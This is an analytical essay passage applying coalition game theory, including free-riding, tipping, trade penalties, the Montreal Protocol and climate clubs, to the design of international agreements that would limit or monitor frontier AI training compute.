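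In the 1990s, economists applied the same conditions to environmental treaties. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then choose how much to cut pollution as if they were a single country, while each outsider acts in its own interest. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) showed that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. A later review, *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997), compares the situation to a game of chicken, in which each country would rather leave the work to others, but some will do it if nobody else will.

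Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models, one with a single round and one with repeated rounds. In both, when many countries shared the resource, a treaty achieved little more than they would have achieved without one.

### Ten identical states

Suppose that ten states could each restrain their AI training. Each member's restraint gives every state, inside or outside, safety worth 1, and it costs that member 3.5 (all the numbers in this game are invented). With n members,

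each member gets n − 3.5

each outsider gets n

In an agreement with only three members, each would lose 0.5, so they would prefer no agreement. With four members, each gains 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would leave too and the first would get nothing, so all four stay. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out. The coalition therefore stops at four, although every state would get 6.5 if all ten joined.

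Now suppose that verification costs 0.5 for each member, plus a shared cost of 2 that the members split equally:

each member gets n − 3.5 − 0.5 − 2/n

If four of the ten states joined, each member would lose 0.5. If five joined, each member would gain 0.6 and each outsider would get 5. A sixth state would get only 1.67 by joining, compared with 5 by staying out, so the coalition stops at five. Each state would get 5.8 if all ten joined.

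The world would gain 6 if the sixth state joined. The five members would gain 5.3 in total and the four remaining outsiders 4, but the sixth state itself would lose 3.3.

When verification costs more, the smallest workable coalition is larger, because members need more safety to justify what they pay. Members also gain less from a coalition of any given size. The shared cost is 2 in every row of the table except the first, where verification is free.

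| Verification cost per member | Stable coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each state would get if all ten joined | The world's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 6.5 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 5 | 5.8 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.67 | 6 | 4.8 | 28 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 5.5 | 10 | 0.80 | none outside | 0.8 | 8 |
| 6.5 | none | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The world gains slightly more when verification has a moderate price than when it is free, because the price brings in extra members whose restraint is worth more than the inspections cost. McEvoy and Stranlund found the same effect in their treaty model, provided enough countries are involved, but in their model the countries that stay out get the whole increase. They suspect governments might block an agreement that benefits free-riders so much. In the second row, each outsider gets more than eight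 times as much as a member.

The game determines how many states join but not which ones. Every state would like to be one of the five that stay out, but if six refuse to join for that reason, there is no agreement.

### Why the largest coalitions may achieve the least

All ten states join in the fifth row of the table, where the world gains only 8. When verification costs 0.5 per member, the world could gain 58, but only half the states join. Barrett is known for this pattern, in which large stable coalitions tend to appear where cooperation adds little. If cooperation were worth much more than it cost, a small group would benefit from going ahead alone, and the other states could rely on that group.

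The pattern is stronger if states can choose how much to restrain themselves. Suppose that each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every state and that q units cost a state q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. A state acting alone stops at 1 unit, where the next bit of restraint would cost it more than it gained. A coalition of n counts the benefit to all its members, so each of them provides n units. With ten states, this gives:

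| Members | Total restraint | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A fourth state would get a payoff of 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out, so the coalition stops at three. It achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. With a hundred states, the coalition would still stop at three and achieve only 0.12%.

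Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, traced this result to an assumption about costs. They proved that a stable coalition has at most three members if each unit of restraint is worth the same and the cost of each further unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. Every cost formula earlier researchers had used met the second condition. But if the cost of each further unit rises quickly at first and then levels off, a stable coalition can be any size.

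A state gains by joining only if the existing members do much more in response. When costs level off as cuts deepen, one more member can lead the coalition to make a large additional cut. A compute agreement might work like this if the main sacrifice were giving up the largest training runs and lowering the ceiling further added little to that sacrifice, but nobody has measured whether this is the case.

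The small coalitions also depend on how outsiders react to members' restraint, which Carraro and Siniscalco say is crucial to the number of members. In the ten-state game, outsiders don't react at all. If they respond to a pause by training more models, each member's restraint is worth less than 1, and a coalition needs more members to break even.

Their review also questions the assumption that there is only one agreement to join. If outsiders can form their own agreements, simple climate models usually produce several coalitions. One version with fifteen identical countries, for example, produces two coalitions, one of nine countries and one of six. Two climate treaties can both reduce the same warming, but two AI blocs, one led by the United States and the other by China, would do little to stop a race between them.

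### Unequal states and payments

AI compute is so unevenly distributed that a game-theoretic model that treats states as identical leaves out an important difference. A large state receives more of the benefit of its own restraint than a small state does, so it may restrain itself whatever the others do.

Suppose there is one large state and three small ones. The large state's restraint provides 4 units of safety and a small state's provides 1, and a state loses 3.5 for each unit it provides. Each unit is worth 4 to the large state, which has more to lose in a catastrophe, and only 1 to a small state. The large state therefore gains 16 from its own restraint and loses 14, so it goes ahead alone. Each small state gains 4 from this without doing anything. A small state that joined would lose 3.5 and gain only 1 more, so all three stay out.

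The large state can change this by paying them. A small state needs at least 2.5 to make joining worthwhile, and its restraint is worth 4 to the large state, so both can gain at any price between 2.5 and 4. If the large state pays 2.5 to each of the three, its net gain rises from 2 to 6.5. This requires no special trust, because the payments stop if a small state leaves. The deals would no longer be worthwhile if verifying each small state cost more than 1.5. A small state that expects such an offer also has a reason not to join for free.

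Payments between identical states are harder to sustain. In the ten-state game with verification, five founders could pay the other five 3.2 each to join. The founders would then have 2.6 each instead of 0.6, and the recruits would have 9 each. But a founder that left while the other nine carried on would also get 9, without paying anyone. That is why Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that transfers can bring in every country only if some countries commit to staying. In a later review, they find that this requirement is weaker when countries differ. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that models with transfers ignore free-riding among the donors, each of whom would prefer the others to pay the recruits.

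In *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, Singer and Musacchio (2009) considered twelve nations that could reduce space debris by removing their satellites from orbit at the end of their working lives. Each nation's benefit was proportional to its share of launches, which ranged from 0.4% to 34%. Without an agreement, the nation with the largest share would remove about 34% of its own satellites and the one with the smallest 0.4%, because each counts only its own share of the benefit.

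The researchers tested all 4,096 possible coalitions and found 1,280 that were stable when members could pay each other. The best of these combined the three largest nations with the three smallest and removed 46% as many satellites as full cooperation would. Their equations give about 19% with no agreement. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three largest nations, which had 64% of the launches, while the three smallest had less than 2%.

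Launch shares are easier to interpret than compute shares, however. A nation with many satellites clearly benefits from less debris and loses little by removing its own old satellites. A state with most of the world's compute also gives up the most when it limits training. If safety depends on nearly complete coverage, the United States would gain little by acting alone, and it might be less safe if China overtook it. The case for a large holder joining regardless of what others do is therefore stronger for an agreement that only monitors training than for one that limits it.

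### States that look further ahead

The analysis so far assumes that a state considering leaving asks only whether the remaining members would carry on or give up at once. A *farsighted* state also asks whether its exit would lead others to leave one after another. According to Carraro and Siniscalco, a coalition of every country can be stable if countries are farsighted.

Full membership is stable in the ten-state game with verification if states are farsighted. If one of the ten members leaves, each of the remaining nine gets 4.8. Each of them would get 5 as an outsider if membership fell to five, so another one leaves. The same happens with eight, seven and six members, and the exits stop at five. The first state to leave therefore ends up with 5 instead of the 5.8 it had as a member, so it would do better to stay.

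This depends on small differences. If verification cost 0.25 per member instead of 0.5, nine members would get slightly more than 5 each and would stay together. One state could then leave and get 9, so the coalition would settle at nine members. Farsightedness also helps keep a large coalition together more than it helps create one. If only five states have joined, the sixth still loses by joining unless it expects the other four outsiders to follow.

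Members could agree in the treaty that everyone's obligations end if anyone leaves. Every state would then stay as long as it preferred the agreement to having none. But if one left, the other nine would be much better off continuing, and the departing state would know this.

The same difficulty arises when states interact repeatedly and can punish those that leave. Suppose one of the ten states leaves and gets 9 for a year. If the others responded by abandoning the agreement forever, the leaver would get nothing from then on. A state that expected this would stay unless it cared very little about the future. But the other nine would each give up 4.8 per year by doing this, so they would be tempted to renegotiate. The repeated model in Barrett's 1994 paper allows only punishments that members would not want to renegotiate, which is partly why he expected so little from treaties among many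 countries.

A milder punishment might be more believable. If the exit caused membership to fall to five after a year, the leaver would get 9 in the first year and 5 in each later year. Staying pays if

5.8 ≥ 9 × (1 − δ) + 5 × δ

where δ is how much a state values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. The condition holds if δ is at least 0.8. A government that thought there was more than a 20% chance each year of someone winning the AI race for good would not meet it, because it could not count on there being a next year in which to be punished.

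Monitoring errors also make punishment more harmful, since members may punish a state that did nothing wrong. In a repeated-game model of climate agreements, Harstad and his co-authors found that countries can reduce the need for long punishments by investing in technology that makes breaking the agreement less tempting. The equivalent for compute might be replacing general-purpose AI chips with ones that can run trained models for customers but are poorly suited to training new ones.

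### When everyone knows where the catastrophe begins

A state gains by free-riding in the ten-state game because its absence reduces everyone's safety only slightly. If catastrophe occurs at a known threshold, a single missing contribution can cause it. The problem then becomes *coordination* rather than free-riding, because each state is willing to do its part as long as it expects enough others to do theirs. Barrett, in his work on catastrophic thresholds, says that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in this situation.

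*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students in Magdeburg, who played a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15.

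In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If each student in a group gave fifteen, the group would reach it exactly and each student would go home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything. If one student then held back a single chip, the group would miss the threshold, and that student would save €1 but lose more than €15. In the other versions, a computer drew the threshold at random from a range centred on 150 after the students had chosen.

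The width of the range determines whether the last expensive chip is worth buying. It costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the buyer, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. With a range of twenty chips it is worth only €0.75. Free-riding should therefore take over once the range is wider than

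€15 / (€1 − €0.05) = 15.8 chips

Before contributing, students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| Threshold (chips) | Outcome in ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | four certain to avoid it, six with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none avoided it | 55% |
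| 135 to 165 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none avoided it; one slightly reduced the risk | 18% |

The students behaved much as the calculation predicts. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from ten chips to twenty, although every group could easily afford enough chips to avoid the loss. Even with a range of 100 to 200, a group that bought every chip would have avoided the loss for certain, and each student would have taken home €30.

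Other experiments found that cooperation was even harder when players did not know the odds of each possible threshold, although groups did better if members signalled early that they would contribute a fair share. However, the more recent *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players contribute more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when they face only gradual damage.

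### Which case AI resembles

Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a catastrophic model. The ceilings in the four proposals compared earlier range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand, whereas the students failed to cooperate when the uncertainty was only about 7% either side of the average. If governments respond to uncertainty as the students did, they would free-ride.

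But the range that states can tolerate depends on how much they expect to lose. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been 158 chips, and cooperation should have been possible even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. So someone who believes that crossing the threshold means human extinction may see a coordination problem, while someone who expects a damaging but limited accident sees free-riding. Research that narrows the range could move governments from free-riding to coordination, though a partial improvement might achieve nothing, as when reducing the students' range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any of the groups.

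There may also be a threshold of coverage above which the United States and China would stop racing, and each of the two could be indispensable to reaching it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes this argument about the same two countries as emitters, where a large one gains by acting if it is confident that enough others will. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 60% and 100%, and the United States had already joined, China's 10% share would raise the chance of reaching it by 25 percentage points. A country with 0.1% would add a quarter of a point, and the benefit might not cover the fixed cost of its membership. The two leaders could then face a coordination problem while the small states free-ride.

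The weakest-link case depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose that ten states each have one capable project and that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to every state. If each project outside the agreement has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, each member's restraint spares every state about 1 unit of expected harm. This is almost exactly the ten-state game, and most states stay out.

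If p is 50%, a member that left the full coalition would save 4.2 in restraint and verification costs and lose 50 in safety, so all ten would stay, as they would for any p above 4.2%. Forming the coalition is still difficult, because the first state to join would reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point while nine other projects continued. But once six had joined, the seventh would gain by joining, and so would each one after it.

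These calculations assume that a state gains only the money and effort it saves by leaving. In a race, it may also gain a lead, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much they would improve the first defector's chance of winning. If the lead added 20 to the gain from leaving, the full coalition would hold only if p were above about 24%.

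Governments may also disagree about whose projects are dangerous. A government that trusts its own developers might put the risk from each rival's project at 50% and the risk from its own at 1%. It would then expect to lose 1 and save 4.2 by leaving. If all ten governments thought this way, each would want the other nine to join but none would stay in, no matter how much they all feared a catastrophe.

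## How trade penalties, shared benefits and entry rules change who joins

A coalition can weaken free-riding by taking something away from the states that stay outside. In the ten-state game with verification, five states joined and the sixth refused, because it would have got 1.67 inside and 5 outside. Suppose that the five members now stop selling AI chips to outsiders and stop buying their AI services, and that this costs each outsider 3.25 (an invented figure, like the rest of the game). With n members,

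each member gets n − 4 − 2/n

each outsider gets n − 3.25

| Members already in | Next state gets by joining | Next state gets by staying out | Penalty that would make it indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 2.71 | 2.75 | 3.29 |
| 7 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 4.78 | 4.75 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 5.80 | 5.75 | 3.20 |

The sixth state still refuses, although it now loses only 0.08 by joining. But if seven states have already joined, the eighth no longer loses by joining, and the ninth and tenth gain. The game therefore has two stable coalitions, one of five states and one of all ten. Economists call the jump from one to the other *tipping*.

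Tipping happens here because members split the shared cost of verification. A state that joins gives up 3 plus its share of that cost, and the share shrinks as membership grows:

penalty needed = 3 + 2/(n + 1)

This effect is small, so tipping occurs only for penalties between 3.20 and 3.33. Real trade penalties would probably grow with the coalition, since losing nine trading partners hurts more than losing five. If each member's boycott added 0.5 to the penalty, a state outside a coalition of five would face a penalty of 2.5 and stay out. With seven members it would face 3.5 and join, and with nine it would face 4.5.

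The order in which states join then matters a lot. Suppose that two of the ten have large markets and the other eight have small ones. A boycott by a large state costs an outsider 1.5, and a boycott by a small state costs it 0.25. If the first five members include both large states, they can impose a penalty of 3.75, so the sixth joins at once and the rest follow. If they include only one large state, the penalty is 2.5 and membership stalls. If all eight small states joined first, they could impose a penalty of only 2, and neither large state would follow.

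With the flat penalty of 3.25, the members could also pay the sixth state to join. It would need 0.08, compared with 3.33 without the penalty. Or the sixth and seventh states could join together, and each would get 2.71 instead of the 1.75 it gets outside a coalition of five.

If penalties fail to bring in new members and membership stays at five, they destroy 16.25 of the 28 that the world would otherwise have gained. They may also hurt the members. Each of the five gains only 0.6 from the agreement, so a boycott that took 0.12 from each member per outsider would cancel that gain. If all ten join, nobody has to impose penalties. The threat is therefore least credible when membership is small, which is when the coalition needs it most.

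### Withholding chips and markets

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that members deny non-members AI chips, the machines that make them and use of the coalition's data centres. Members would also restrict non-members' supplies of raw materials for AI hardware and ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries. They would bar their own citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping prohibited AI research anywhere in the world.

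Denying chips to an outsider makes it less dangerous as well as poorer. Members therefore have a reason to keep denying them even if the outsider never joins, which makes the threat more credible than one that serves only as punishment. But outsiders can use the chips they already own until these wear out, so the penalty takes time to work and may not matter to a government that thinks the AI race will be over in two years.

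The coalition loses sales, and the loss falls mainly on the few members that control the supply chain. Any one of them can ruin the policy by continuing to sell. When the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, it needed cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the chipmaking equipment (CNAS, 2023).

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the allies quarrelled and broke the rules even though conditions for cooperation were very favourable. In the best-known case, Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The United States then caused crises within its alliances by trying to enforce its controls on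 allied companies.

The same analysis attributes the Soviet lag to an economy that could not use the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese companies absorb banned technology and improve on it. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* also describes an argument that overly strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing products. Both points matter much more if China is outside the agreement. If China and the United States are both members, no country left outside is likely to build its own advanced chips soon.

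One advantage of an import ban is that companies inside the coalition would like it, because it would protect them from foreign competitors that avoid the cost of inspections. But their customers would pay higher prices. Members without AI companies would pay these prices too and get no protection in return, so they would be the first to want exceptions. A ban would also do little to a government that wants AI for its army and sells none abroad. Nor can customs officers stop a model that anyone can download.

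For harder cases, the MIRI team cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced severe sanctions. This example does little to show that penalties gain members, because North Korea kept its weapons and stayed out. As a last resort, the team proposes sabotaging, seizing or disabling the outsider's hardware, which might prevent a dangerous project without persuading anyone to sign.

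Trade penalties should work best on states that give up least by joining. A country with no frontier developer loses almost nothing under a ceiling on training, so even a modest penalty could be enough to make it join. A country that hopes to win the AI race gives up far more. If the United States or China stayed out for that reason, probably no tariff would persuade it to join.

### Sharing compute and costs

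The MIRI team would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial AI, and would offer poorer countries technical help and cover part of their costs. Former AI developers would receive paid positions in safer research, so outsiders would have to pay more to hire them.

A benefit worth 3.25 to members gives a state the same incentive to join as a penalty of 3.25 on outsiders. But the benefit costs the coalition more, because members have to keep providing it after the state joins, while a penalty that persuades states to join is never imposed. This favours benefits that cost members less to provide than they are worth to the recipient. Compute could be one of these if the agreement limited training, because the limit would leave chips free for other work. If the agreement only monitored training, members would have to take the chips away from paying customers.

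Small countries would also need to believe that their access would last. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order came on 12 June and covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Although no compute agreement was involved, a government that had given up its own AI project in return for access to American models would see how quickly it could lose that access.

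The coalition could make the offer more believable by placing chips in the small member's territory. The member could then keep the chips if the others broke their promise, but also if it broke its own. A jointly guarded data centre in a neutral country might suit both sides better.

Paying a small member's verification costs is much simpler. The expense would be minor for the founders, and they could make each year's payment conditional on the country having admitted inspectors.

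### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have successfully combined penalties and payments at least once, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, members could no longer import these chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could no longer export them to non-members. The protocol also restricted trade in products containing the chemicals. Members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, but decided this was impractical.

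A compute coalition would face the same difficulty. It could ban a foreign chatbot but would have great trouble identifying a car or drug designed with a foreign model.

The protocol exempted non-members that could show they were following its limits, so the penalty depended more on a country's conduct than on whether it had signed. Developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years to comply. In 1990, members added a fund to pay these countries' costs. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined.

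China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. By the end of 1995 the protocol had grown from its original 30 members to about 150, and in 2009 it became the first environmental treaty that every UN member had ratified. This is roughly the pattern tipping would produce, since each country that joined left those outside with fewer places to buy CFCs or sell products containing them. Barrett credits the trade restrictions with turning a free-riding problem into a coordination problem.

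The history does not show how much the trade restrictions contributed to countries' decisions to join, because the fund and the restrictions arrived within a few years of each other. China and India had refused to join without money. South Korea, which exported goods containing CFCs, is the usual example of a country that joined because of the restrictions. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap.

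The comparison between the Montreal Protocol and AI is limited because a refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, but nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI model. A leading state would give up far more by limiting training than any country gave up under the protocol, so the coalition would need much larger penalties. An agreement that only monitors compute is closer to the Montreal Protocol.

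### Climate clubs

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how large a trade penalty would have to be to get countries to join a climate agreement. Members of his proposed *climate club* would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with tariffs from zero to 10%.

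Without a tariff, no climate club that made substantial emissions cuts was stable. A tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in every region at a carbon price of $25, but even a 10% tariff was not enough at $100. The more members have to give up, the larger the penalty must be. By the same reasoning, sanctions that were enough to make countries declare their chips might be much too weak to make them stop training.

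Nordhaus's tariff is also an unusually credible threat, because a small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it when foreign exporters lower their prices to keep their customers. A country that refuses to sell chips earns nothing from the refusal. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. A compute coalition could not count on outsiders holding back, especially if they included China, which supplies many of the minerals that chipmakers need.

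Nordhaus tested a club that was already formed, and Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and their co-authors later simulated how one might grow from a few founders among 141 actors, counting the European Union as one. Each member had to spend 1% of its national income on cutting emissions. In return it got better access to the other members' markets, which was worth more the larger their combined economies were.

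With no trade benefit, founders could not recruit anyone. With a moderate benefit, enough for the United States and the EU to each gain about 0.6% of income from a club of two, the EU alone could attract China, India and Indonesia. When that gain was about 0.75%, almost every founding group ended up with the whole world as members. Participation tended to jump twice, first when a few large emitters joined and again when nearly everyone else followed.

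The exceptions were China acting alone and a group of the thirty countries most vulnerable to climate change. Even with the largest trade benefit, the thirty recruited only China. They had the most to lose from warming, but their markets were too small to attract other countries. This matches the version of the ten-state game in which eight small states could not get the two large ones to join.

The simulated founders could also promise to cut their own emissions further if a particular country joined. These promises achieved little on their own, but when combined with the moderate trade benefit, they expanded every club to cover around 80% of world emissions. In a compute agreement, the United States might similarly offer to lower its own ceiling on training if China joined. However, the simulation assumed that everyone keeps such promises.

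In these simulations, raising the damage from climate change never reduced participation and usually increased it. In Barrett's models, by contrast, large coalitions form mainly where cooperation adds little. The difference may arise because the simulated founders join even at a loss and leave only if they would be better off with no club. It is unclear whether any government would behave this way over AI. Weischer, Morgan and Patel examined seventeen real climate clubs and found that they were little more than forums for discussion.

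### When an agreement starts

An entry rule can bring a coalition past its tipping point before the treaty binds any state. Suppose the treaty in the ten-state game takes effect only once eight states have ratified it, and the penalty of 3.25 starts the same day. Each of the eight then gets 3.75 if all ratify and nothing if one of them refuses, so none has a reason to refuse. The other two also gain slightly by joining. Without the penalty, the two outsiders would get 8 each, and every state would try to be one of them.

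To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries with at least two thirds of world consumption. If a compute treaty used the same two-thirds threshold, the United States would meet it alone, because it holds about 72% of the compute. At 80%, the United States could bring the treaty into force with either China or a large enough group of other countries. Only a threshold above 90% would require both the United States and China to join, and they would then also have to wait for many of the other countries.

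Negotiators could instead name the states that must join before an agreement takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44 states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated it, and comes into force only after all of them ratify it. This rule prevents the treaty from binding some likely nuclear powers while others stay out, but it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty. Since Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the required ratifications have been missing, including those of the United States and China.

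The signatories built the monitoring network anyway, but they cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. A compute agreement could likewise start a chip registry and develop inspection equipment before its entry conditions were met. A short list of required members would be much safer than a long one. If only the United States and China had to join, each could still veto the agreement, but each could probably have blocked a useful limit without such a rule.

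States might also join more readily if the heaviest obligations came later. The MIRI team proposes beginning with transparency and confidence-building, then developing verification, and establishing the commitments gradually. In the ten-state game with a penalty, if all ten states joined while obligations were light, none would gain by leaving when the full rules began, because each would get 5.80 by staying and 5.75 by leaving.

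However, if the full rules lowered each member's payoff by just 0.1 more than expected, states would leave one by one until only five remained. States that foresaw these exits might stay, since the first to leave would end up with a payoff of 1.75. Even so, a coalition that relies on light early obligations should avoid making later ones more burdensome than it has announced.

### When a member may leave

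Easy exit makes joining less risky but the coalition less dependable. The MIRI team leans towards dependability. Under its proposal, a withdrawing state would spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could produce superintelligence. If it then raced to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still take action against it, from sanctions to disabling its hardware.

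The United States seems very unlikely to dismantle most of the world's AI compute to leave a treaty. The rule might hold for smaller members, which could never defy the rest, but it could also deter them from joining. In the ten-state game, the eighth state is indifferent between joining and staying out, so even a small chance of a burdensome exit would keep it out, and the coalition would never reach its tipping point.

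Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal. He imagines that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit training compute, and that a lagging country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when building began would be free to act by the time the outsider could start training. With a twelve-month notice period, they would remain bound for another eight months.

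The four months' notice that Finke proposes for withdrawal is short by historical standards. He places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months. Like that treaty, his proposal would let a state leave only after extraordinary events, which it would have to disclose. These conditions may not prevent disputes in practice, since governments still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was legitimate.

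The two notice periods are based on different expectations about outsiders. Finke assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict growth in an outsider's compute, but says this assumption may be wrong if members monitor compute on a large scale. The MIRI team expects members to deny outsiders chips and stop dangerous projects, by force if necessary. If that worked, members would rarely need to leave quickly, but if it failed, they would probably break the agreement rather than wait out a long notice period.

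Finke's calculation also protects only the state that leaves. A government that wanted to race could prepare in secret and then need only four more months after giving notice. Inspectors would therefore have to keep full access until the notice expired. Members could later shorten the notice period if data centres became faster to build.

Even if an agreement has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this could apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. He prefers an agreement that runs for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. A government that fears being unable to leave may find this easier to accept than an indefinite ban, but developers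 that expected the limits to end could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training.

### Like-minded states or everyone

Trade penalties can only push countries to join an agreement if its rules let them in. This is central to a dispute about whether democracies should start one without China.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, share AI's economic benefits and defend one another. The coalition would start with ideologically aligned countries and gradually admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Amodei wants the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to keep growing, which is a tipping strategy.

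But members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. For the Chinese government, that could mean changing how it rules as well as declaring its chips. If China considers this impossible, a larger penalty will not make it join, but will give it more reason to build its own supply chain. In the climate-club simulations, by contrast, any country willing to cut its emissions could become a member.

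In a later proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination that includes authoritarian governments as far as verification allows, though he says these steps need not happen strictly in order. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he still supports chip restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

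Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute) that the risks Amodei describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with AI, for example, would threaten every country, whatever its government. Ryan argues that verification has to cover the places where the risks are, including those that democracies do not trust, and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He points out that governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections for rivals as well as friends.

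Ryan proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that verification may be difficult, and recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, after a decade of work. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it also shows the risk of negotiating with everyone at once, since a great power can still refuse the result. Under his plan, states would gain a voice but face no penalty for staying out, which leaves free-riding largely unsolved.

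Which side is right depends on why members want coverage. A coalition of every country except China could cover at most about 90% of the world's compute, and a coalition limited to democracies would cover less. If an agreement's value is proportional to the compute it covers, such a coalition is an excellent start. But if the main danger is a race with China, it might achieve almost nothing, and denying China chips would do more to help members win that race than to end it.

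The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended starting with the United States and China, which could define urgent safety concerns and share research. The think tank IFP proposed two tracks, in which the United States and China would prepare verification measures in their bilateral dialogue while countries with national AI institutes worked together on the technology. Neither group would have to wait for the other, and equipment developed on one track could be used on the other.

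### Whether middle powers could begin

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) suggests that middle powers pool their resources, since many want a say in AI standards but lack the compute to build rival frontier models. It puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5%. Other advocates would start with Europe's largest economies, or just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and keep membership open to Canada, Japan, South Korea and eventually the two countries leading in AI.

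Judged only by its compute, such a group would resemble the thirty vulnerable countries in the climate simulations. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also control parts of the chip supply chain, and together they could impose a serious penalty on almost any country. Doing so would be painful, because their chip companies would have to stop selling to their best customers and Washington could respond with trade or military pressure. The threat is more believable against a single outsider than against the United States and China together.

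Middle powers could more easily begin with inspections. They could test methods for counting chips and protecting secrets in their own data centres, and later offer their trained staff and equipment to a larger agreement. With Malaysia's permission, inspectors could examine some of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor, even before China signed an agreement.
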